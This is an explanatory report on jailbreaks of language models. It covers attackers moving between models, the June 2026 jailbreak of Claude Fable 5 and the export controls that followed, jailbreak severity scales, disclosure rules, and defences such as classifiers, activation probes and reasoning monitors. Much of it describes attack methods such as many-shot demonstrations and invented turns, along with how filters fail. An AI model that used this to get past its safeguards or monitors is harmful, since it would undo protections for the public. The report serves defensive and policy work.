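An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If model i gives a usable answer with probability sᵢ, and the models fail independently, the chance of getting an answer from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

If an attacker has a 5%, 5% and 60% chance of jailbreaking three models, and the attempts are independent, the chance of jailbreaking at least one is 64%. Making the first two models impossible to break would lower it only to 60%. The cost of finding a jailbreak also differs greatly between providers, so an attacker who compares them can save money as well as time.

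ASIS International reports that Boko Haram members combined AI tools and, when one refused a question, took it elsewhere. They may not always have needed a jailbreak. In tests by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

Attackers can also move between models from the same company. In Anthropic's misuse report, every case except one involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, which it credits to the stronger safeguards on those models. But attackers may have chosen models with weaker safeguards, or may not yet have had much time with the newer ones. GovAI recommends that developers report on the safeguards for each major version of a deployment, because the same model may have different protections on different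 platforms.

If the model with the weakest safeguards is also the least capable, an attacker who switches to it may not get useful help with a hard task. The relevant comparison for such a task is with the easiest model to break among those capable enough to do it. A provider whose model is clearly the most capable in a dangerous subject can therefore reduce the total risk by itself, at least until a rival or an open-weight model catches up. Where several models are equally useful to an attacker, better safeguards on one of them mostly send the attacker to the others. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

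## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and what did the Fable 5 dispute show?

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to settle the question. Anthropic and others have since proposed scales for grading jailbreaks.

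### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public.

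Researchers at Amazon then got around the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too.

According to CNAS, the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. On 12 June, it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. The order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

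The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier trained to block the reported technique.

Anthropic describes Amazon's method only as prompting, and neither Anthropic nor CNAS mentions demonstrations. The case shows how a government may react to a prompt-only jailbreak, but it isn't evidence that in-context jailbreaks work on Fable 5.

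### What Anthropic and the government disagreed about

CNAS reports that Anthropic at first called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only "verbal evidence". Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

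Anthropic also said that its safeguards had blocked such ordinary work because it sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, which makes it harder for a harmful one to get through. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only unblocks requests within the margin carries little risk. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind.

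The comparison with other models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the same prompts worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, comparing models on easier flaws wouldn't show that. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but describes no tests on harder targets. It also doesn't say how much guidance the weaker models had, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find when you know which part of the program to search.

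The exploit code is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's claim that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic listed exploit development as a high-risk activity that it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block, so the safeguards were apparently supposed to stop this answer. However, code that demonstrates a flaw is far from a finished attack, and defenders write it too.

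The government's reasoning is harder to reconstruct. CNAS reports that the administration stressed that its source was a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials deciding on 12 June had reason to worry, because the public model had the underlying abilities of Mythos 5, someone had bypassed its safeguards within three days, and nobody had yet measured how far the technique extended. According to Anthropic's model card, the UK AI Security Institute had also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

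Much of the dispute was really about the threat model. In the table, the government's positions are inferences, mostly from what it did.

| Part of the threat model | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who can already use other companies' models | Any foreign national, including skilled state hackers |
| Gain | What Fable 5 adds to those other models | What the underlying model can do once its safeguards fail |
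| Breadth | A few tasks inside the safety margin | Unknown, and possibly wide |
| Action while the evidence is incomplete | Keep the model available | Restrict it |

The government may have singled out foreigners only because export controls were the quickest legal power available. An American criminal with the same prompts would have been just as dangerous.

On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what Amazon had found. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The fix also suggests that little was at stake, because Anthropic passes requests blocked by the classifier to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had this evidence only after two weeks of joint work, and officials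 couldn't have known on 12 June how the tests would turn out. If they made a mistake, it was choosing a measure that cut off every customer before anyone had done the tests.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Security teams have long graded software flaws from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic started work on an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), it was meant to focus on a jailbreak's outcomes and impact rather than just on whether one is possible.

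Anthropic published an early draft after Fable 5's return. It covers only cyberattacks, and sorts jailbreaks into five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
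- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

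A jailbreak can be trivial to use and still give an expert hacker nothing new, because ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models, while capability gain concerns expertise in hacking.

The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher than this but never lower. Reasons to raise it include that a single output is dangerous by itself, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or that the developer can't fix the weakness soon.

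Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the risks if each point, like each step up in level, represents a multiple. That would fit the risk chain, in which the conditions for harm multiply. Suppose each point on any axis stands for a threefold increase in risk. If a jailbreak gains two points for ease and loses two for capability gain, its risk is multiplied by nine and then divided by nine, so its total score should stay the same.

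Zero is a problem for this arithmetic because it makes a product zero but usually not a sum. The draft therefore has a special rule that if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

This rule gives the first score a lot of weight. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique added nothing to what other models could do, so it would presumably be CJS-0. A grader who suspected that the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities might have given it anything up to 4 for capability gain. With a shared scale in June, the two sides would have seen where they disagreed, but would still have needed tests on harder targets to find out who was right.

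### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Jailbreaking a model to find the flaw around the time it became public, in December 2021, would have been serious because no other tool could find it then. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to judge one jailbreak on a given day, but over time it can hide the total danger. If three companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what an attacker can get from the other two. Each company could then report low-severity jailbreaks, although attackers would be much better off than if all three models were secure. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 one that OpenAI uses for biology and chemistry, avoids this problem. A regulator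 might want both measurements, one to decide how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak and the other to track the total danger.

### Scoring a jailbreak that anyone can type

Two hypothetical jailbreaks get the same answers from the same model. The answers help with several kinds of intrusion and are useful to a moderately skilled attacker but not to an expert. One jailbreak requires special software that builds a new prompt for each request. The other is a page of demonstrations that anyone can paste into a message, and it works about one time in four.

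Anthropic's draft is specific enough to compare them roughly, axis by axis.

| Axis | Needs special software | Anyone can type it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Medium | Medium | The answers are the same |
| Breadth | Medium | Medium | Both work on the same tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | Fairly high | The user pastes text and tries about four times on average |
| Discoverability while confidential | 0 | 0 | Only the finder and the developer know the method |
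| Discoverability once published | Full | Full | Anyone can obtain either method |

An attack that needs no tools clearly scores higher on only one of the four measures. It may sometimes score higher on discoverability too, because more people can look for a method that consists only of text. A discoverability score of 0 for a confidential prompt therefore seems too low. In FAR.AI's tests, one expert and a random search found much the same weaknesses, so the person who reported a prompt may not be the only one to have found it. Anthropic partly allows for this by giving the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public.

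Publishing an attack immediately raises its discoverability to the maximum, even though the attack itself hasn't changed. Being hard to discover is almost the only remaining protection against the pasted prompt, whereas someone who reads about the software-based attack still has to build or obtain the software.

The scale also scores capability gain lower when a jailbreak helps only novices, who are the people a tool-free attack adds to the pool of attackers. None of the four axes directly measures how many people would try the jailbreak, so the scale could understate the combined harm that thousands of novices might do.

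### Other proposed scales

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two of them, universality and "unlocks", roughly match breadth and capability gain in Anthropic's draft. Diffusion combines who can obtain a jailbreak with who can reproduce it, so a prompt that anyone can copy would score higher. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, although a single answer about hacking helps an attacker far less than an agent that carries out the intrusion.

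0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, another scheme modelled on CVSS, also scores how many models and companies a technique affects. This could matter a great deal for in-context jailbreaks, because all large language models learn from their prompts. But a technique that affects more models doesn't necessarily produce a larger capability gain. A prompt that breaks ten equally capable models is a bigger problem for the industry than one that breaks a single model, but it gives the attacker little extra capability.

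The industry's version followed in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported for Tom's Hardware that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Ferreira's headline, the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of the four dimensions in Anthropic's draft, but the resemblance doesn't show that the Forum adopted the draft's levels or scoring rules. Anyone who quotes a severity rating should therefore name the scale and its version.

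### What a researcher can report

A severity scale is useful only if developers hear about jailbreaks and someone grades them honestly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that researchers often had no good way to report jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they aren't neutral, but most of their complaints concern published rules that anyone can check. The table shows the situation they described. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone to reveal certain information.

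| Jailbreak | Where to report it | What the researcher may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, on Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's open programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws | The findings, once the timing is coordinated with Anthropic; other affected developers can be told too |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models | The developer's reward programme, if it accepts the researcher | Nothing outside the programme without the developer's consent |
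| Any, on Google's models | A feedback button or a legal complaint form | No NDA applies, but Google promises no action |
| Any, on SpaceXAI's models | An email address | No NDA applies, but a reply isn't assured |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Meta excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws.

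Anthropic's rules for reporting and discussing jailbreaks differ by subject. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Participants who look for biological and chemical jailbreaks may not discuss even the problems Anthropic has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure Anthropic came under in June. Another possible reason is that the details of a biological jailbreak could do more lasting harm, but this hardly justifies keeping the existence of a jailbreak secret once it no longer works.

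Researchers also take a legal risk before they report anything. Testing whether a model will give harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and developers' promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Developers have a reason to avoid reports too, since a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them.

Prompt-only jailbreaks are especially awkward to disclose because the full prompt is the attack, whereas a researcher can often describe a software flaw without supplying a working attack. The safest course is to send the complete prompt and the harmful answers only to the developer, and publish at most a general description after a fix. Outsiders then cannot check how severe the jailbreak was, so they have to trust the developer's own grade.

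### The reforms proposed in August

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Each developer would accept reports year-round on every major kind of harm. It would also publish its grading rules and, ideally, allow appeals to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

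The fourth change is for developers to share jailbreaks and fixes with each other regularly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its member firms already have an agreement, signed in March 2025, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with jailbreaks as one example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use the agreement.

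For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by one standard and alert every affected developer at once. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited period while developers worked on a fix, and could then publish and collect a reward. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center.

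CNAS would give the central role to the government instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and match the response to the risk. Possible responses range from a patch to identity checks to withdrawing the model from the public. In June, the government went almost straight to withdrawal.

The two proposals could work together, with a clearinghouse receiving reports and a government body checking the most dangerous ones. Government testers can handle classified information and have legal powers that a charity or university lacks. But some researchers, especially outside the United States, may not want to send their findings to the NSA, which hacks foreign computer systems. Either body would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for theft.

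A fixed deadline for publication is harder to justify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Each claim can hold for different attacks. A filter may recognise one published set of demonstrations within days, but the developer can't remove the model's ability to learn from examples, because customers rely on that ability.

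## Which defences take away something the attacker needs?

An in-context jailbreak relies on the model's ability to learn from examples. The attacker also needs room in the prompt for the demonstrations, a way to get the answer out, and an account to send the prompt from. A provider can restrict any of these three, but doing so makes the service somewhat worse for its other customers.

| What the attacker needs | Defence | How much it helps | Main cost |
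|---|---|---|---|
| Control of earlier turns | Strip or reject invented conversation | Little, if the attack fits in one message | Developers lose freedom to edit conversations |
| A long prompt | A shorter context window | Stops hundreds of demonstrations, but not ten | Long documents no longer fit |
| Demonstrations that sway the model | Targeted training, or a refusal added to the prompt | A lot, in small tests against known attacks | Slightly worse ordinary answers, some needless refusals |
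| Delivery of the answer | Classifiers, reasoning monitors and activation probes | A lot, in long tests with human attackers | False alarms and computing costs |
| Repeated tries | Rate limits and bans | Depends on how soon the provider notices | Some innocent customers lose access |
| Anonymity | Identity checks, trusted access and stored records | Makes bans harder to evade | Privacy, and access for people who can't qualify |

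### Control over the prompt

The invented exchanges in a many-shot prompt usually have speaker labels. Input sanitisation strips these labels from anything a user submits, so the user can't pass off part of a message as the model's replies.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested sanitisation and extra training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 100 attacks from each of four collections, with 48 demonstrations per attack (28 in the third collection). Three collections contained harmful questions, and in the fourth the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the user. The table gives the share of answers judged inappropriate, averaged over two judge models.

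| Collection | No defence | Sanitisation | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sanitisation forced the attacker to make up substitute labels, and that alone stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this is partly because such a small model can't understand unfamiliar labels. A larger model might understand them, so the result may not carry over to commercial models. The layout tests by Anil and colleagues also suggest that it may not, because the many-shot curve kept its slope.

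Sanitisation also can't stop an API caller from writing earlier turns in the list of past messages that Anthropic's API officially accepts with each request. Anthropic's check for edits around Claude's genuine reasoning doesn't prevent this either, and developers whose requests fail the check can choose to have the API drop the reasoning and continue.

A provider could go further and reject any reply that its own model didn't write. That would break many legitimate applications. Developers edit conversations to shorten them or add reminders, and some write example replies to show the format they want. The check also wouldn't stop Polyakov and Kuznetsov's attack, which fits in a single user message.

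Shortening the context window would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, according to Anil and colleagues. They looked for other solutions because customers benefit from long inputs. A window of about 4,000 tokens, typical in early 2023, would be too small for hundreds of demonstrations or most long documents, but it would still fit ten short demonstrations.

### Training against many-shot prompts

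For the training in the table, Ackerman and Panickssery used about 4,000 examples, some of them many-shot attacks that ended with the model behaving properly and the rest ordinary conversations. The training flattened the many-shot curve, so further demonstrations helped the attacker much less or not at all. In earlier work by Anil and colleagues, training had lowered the starting likelihood of harmful answers but left the slope of the curve unchanged.

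Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to including attacks with made-up labels in the training. The length of the attacks may matter too. Anil and colleagues tested their model on longer attacks than they had trained it on. Ackerman and Panickssery's test was easier, because they trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful questions and tested on attacks with no more than 48.

The paper estimates that the trained model would start to fail on the first collection at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which it describes as four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. But Llama 3.1 8B can take 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send a 32,000-token prompt, and the training may only have delayed the attack on that collection. On the other three, the curve was flat or moved slightly in the defender's favour.

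The side effects were small. The model learned a new task from examples as well as it had before, and it refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answer 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied training conversations would fix this.

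Ackerman and Panickssery also tried changing the model's activations instead of retraining it. Small changes didn't stop the jailbreaks, and large ones also disrupted ordinary in-context learning.

Unlike a provider's filters, training stays with an open-weight model after somebody downloads it. But anyone with the weights can undo it by training the model further.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

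SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed in May 2026, adds one demonstration to the end of every prompt, after the user's request, without changing the model's weights. The demonstration consists of a harmful request and a clear refusal, and it is the same for every user and every model. The table shows how often many-shot attacks succeeded on HarmBench requests.

| Model | Without SafeEnd | With SafeEnd |
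|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The table may overstate how much SafeEnd improves the rates at 32 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues present the figures without SafeEnd as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere in the paper Qwen's rate is 22.0% at 32 and reaches 39.5% only at 256. Llama's 63.5% is reported there as its peak, at 64 demonstrations. With SafeEnd, both models' rates stayed at or below the figures in the table up to 256 demonstrations.

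Most of the benefit depended on where the refusal was placed. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle, and 4.2% when it came at the end. These results fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' drift theory. The theory adds the refusal's push on the activations to the push from the harmful demonstrations, so the refusal's position shouldn't matter. A simpler explanation is that models give more weight to the end of the prompt.

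SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. It added about 0.05 seconds to a request with 64 demonstrations, and Llama's average score on seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Needless refusals hardly changed on Llama, but on Qwen they rose from 1.6% to 3.2% in one of two tests. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model on conversations, stopped fewer attacks and caused more needless refusals. It left Llama with a 25.0% attack success rate and raised needless refusals from 9.0% to 28.0% in one test.

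A company that builds on someone else's API could add a demonstration like this itself. The demonstration doesn't protect a downloaded model, because an attacker who runs the model can leave it out.

### Classifiers that read the question and the answer

An attacker has to receive the harmful answer, no matter how they build the prompt. A filter on the answer can therefore work against many kinds of jailbreak, including ones its designers never saw.

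In 2024, filters on the prompt already worked better than retraining. Anil and colleagues classified and modified prompts before passing them to the model, which in one case reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2%. This result comes from early models and attacks, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic followed it in 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers, which check both the prompt and the answer. The company writes rules about what Claude may help with (college chemistry homework, for instance, but not making chemical weapons) and uses them to generate training examples for the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

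Cunningham and colleagues then looked for a stronger design that used less compute. The older system checked prompts and answers separately, so it could miss answers that look harmless without the question. Their new classifier reads both together and checks the answer as the model writes it. To save compute, they screen all traffic with a fast filter and send only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate one.

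The table compares four defence designs, all meant to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a serious break if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious breaks found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Extra computing, compared with the older design |
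|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks (older design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with an activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computing is large and clear. The final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

False alarms fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

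If a classifier checks the answer while the model writes it, the user doesn't have to wait for a complete answer to pass inspection, but may read part of a harmful one before the classifier stops it. *DoubtProbe* avoids this by holding the whole answer back, which causes a delay.

### Activation probes and reasoning monitors

The fast filter in the final design is a linear probe. It uses the activations that the model has to compute anyway, and at each token it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

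P(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

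In a month of testing on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the slower classifier. After combining the two scores, the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm uses some computing but doesn't usually lead to a refusal.

A second filter helps most when it catches attacks that the first one misses. The probe and one separate classifier together blocked more attacks than two separate classifiers did. This is probably because the probe's and the classifier's scores on past jailbreak attempts agreed less than the two classifiers' scores did.

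But Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in that comparison to at most 20,000 tokens. Many-shot prompts can be several times longer, so the comparison doesn't show how well a probe works on the longest attacks.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks dangerous subjects in two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attack. However, every legitimate biology question then goes on to the second check, which uses more compute.

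Timm and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may reveal that it is about to comply, even if the final answer is in code or another language. Users don't normally see the reasoning, so a provider doesn't have to train the model to follow users' style instructions there, which may make the reasoning harder for an attacker to disguise. But a monitor that reads the reasoning can only catch what the model writes down.

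SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI combines both kinds of monitor in its research. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token, and automated investigators then read the reasoning and tool use behind anything unusual. The system is meant to catch misbehaving models rather than malicious customers.

Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring reasoning and activations, and filtering prompts and answers in the context of the whole conversation. They also want developers to train models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and to test combinations of jailbreak techniques as well as single ones. These recommendations are deliberately modest, because FAR.AI's minimum standard includes only defences that other companies have already described and deployed. The safeguards that held up best in FAR.AI's tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both been working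 on layered defences for over a year.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfect and that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked. The standard objection to a new defence is therefore that its designers tested it only on existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show how much this matters.

The objection applies to both defences that target demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their trained model on fixed attacks similar to those in its training. Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on four published kinds of attack that predate it. Some of these adjust to the model's replies, but none was designed to beat SafeEnd. The attacks' low success rates are therefore good evidence that the defences work against today's known attacks, but only weak evidence that they would stop someone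 who has read the papers.

Anthropic's classifiers have faced a harder test, in which people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system and could change their approach after each failure. They found one serious break, which took 30 hours, but no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

This shows that the new system is hard to break, but it is weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the older one, because there were so few breaks. If the two systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, luck alone would still produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time.

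The same caution applies to the classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 after the dispute in June. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise that technique, so the figure doesn't predict how well it would block a new one.

### Repeated tries and new accounts

A rate limit does little against a patient attacker. If each try has a 2% chance of success, 34 independent tries give about an even chance of at least one harmful answer. An attacker limited to ten requests a minute could send all 34 in under four minutes.

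Bans can do much more. If each failed try also carries a 10% chance that the provider closes the account, the chance of ever succeeding from that account is

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

where p is the chance of success per try and q is the chance of a ban after a failure. With these numbers, it is 17%. But an attacker who can open four accounts is back to an even chance. Bans therefore work best together with identity checks, because a ban only hurts as much as it costs to get another account.

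Where OpenAI requires verification, its rule of one verification per person makes a ban harder for an attacker to get around. Anthropic has made some progress against people who copy its models. On several recent models, an account can no longer use reasoning that came from an unrelated account, so someone who returns after a ban can't reuse reasoning from the old account. They can still reuse a jailbreak prompt, because it is only text and works just as well from a new account.

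Providers also can't ban everyone who triggers a filter. If 0.05% of harmless requests cause a false alarm, a developer who sends 2,000 of them has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Looking for patterns over time makes more sense, and Anthropic includes this kind of retrospective analysis among Fable 5's defences.

A provider can also offer trusted access, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted professionals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Members of the life sciences programme get safeguards designed for professional research, while the restrictions on other subjects stay in place. This is less crude than one level of strictness for everyone, but it excludes legitimate researchers who can't qualify. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, only a group of US organisations could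 use it. A stolen account is also more dangerous if it belongs to a trusted customer.

Finding patterns of misuse requires keeping records of what customers send. Many companies don't want to leave confidential material with an AI provider, and some have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. To address this, Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review.

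This should work well against a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a company's API key, because the company wants to catch them too. It would be a weak check if the company itself were the attacker. The system is only for eligible businesses, so a novice with a personal account couldn't use it to avoid Anthropic's own checks.

### What ordinary customers give up

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork often went to a less capable model. The company preferred this to delaying the whole release by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

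In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced these interruptions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic considers Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. In the announcement, Anthropic gives no comparable figure for attacks and says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use material, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more than the old one did.

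The classifier that Anthropic added after the June dispute flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which are among the most common uses of the model. Programmers whose requests were flagged still got an answer, but from a weaker model than the one they had chosen.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of this came from a rule change rather than a better classifier. Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, although requests to write code that exploits them still go to an Opus model. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities, so much of what counted as a jailbreak then would now be permitted.
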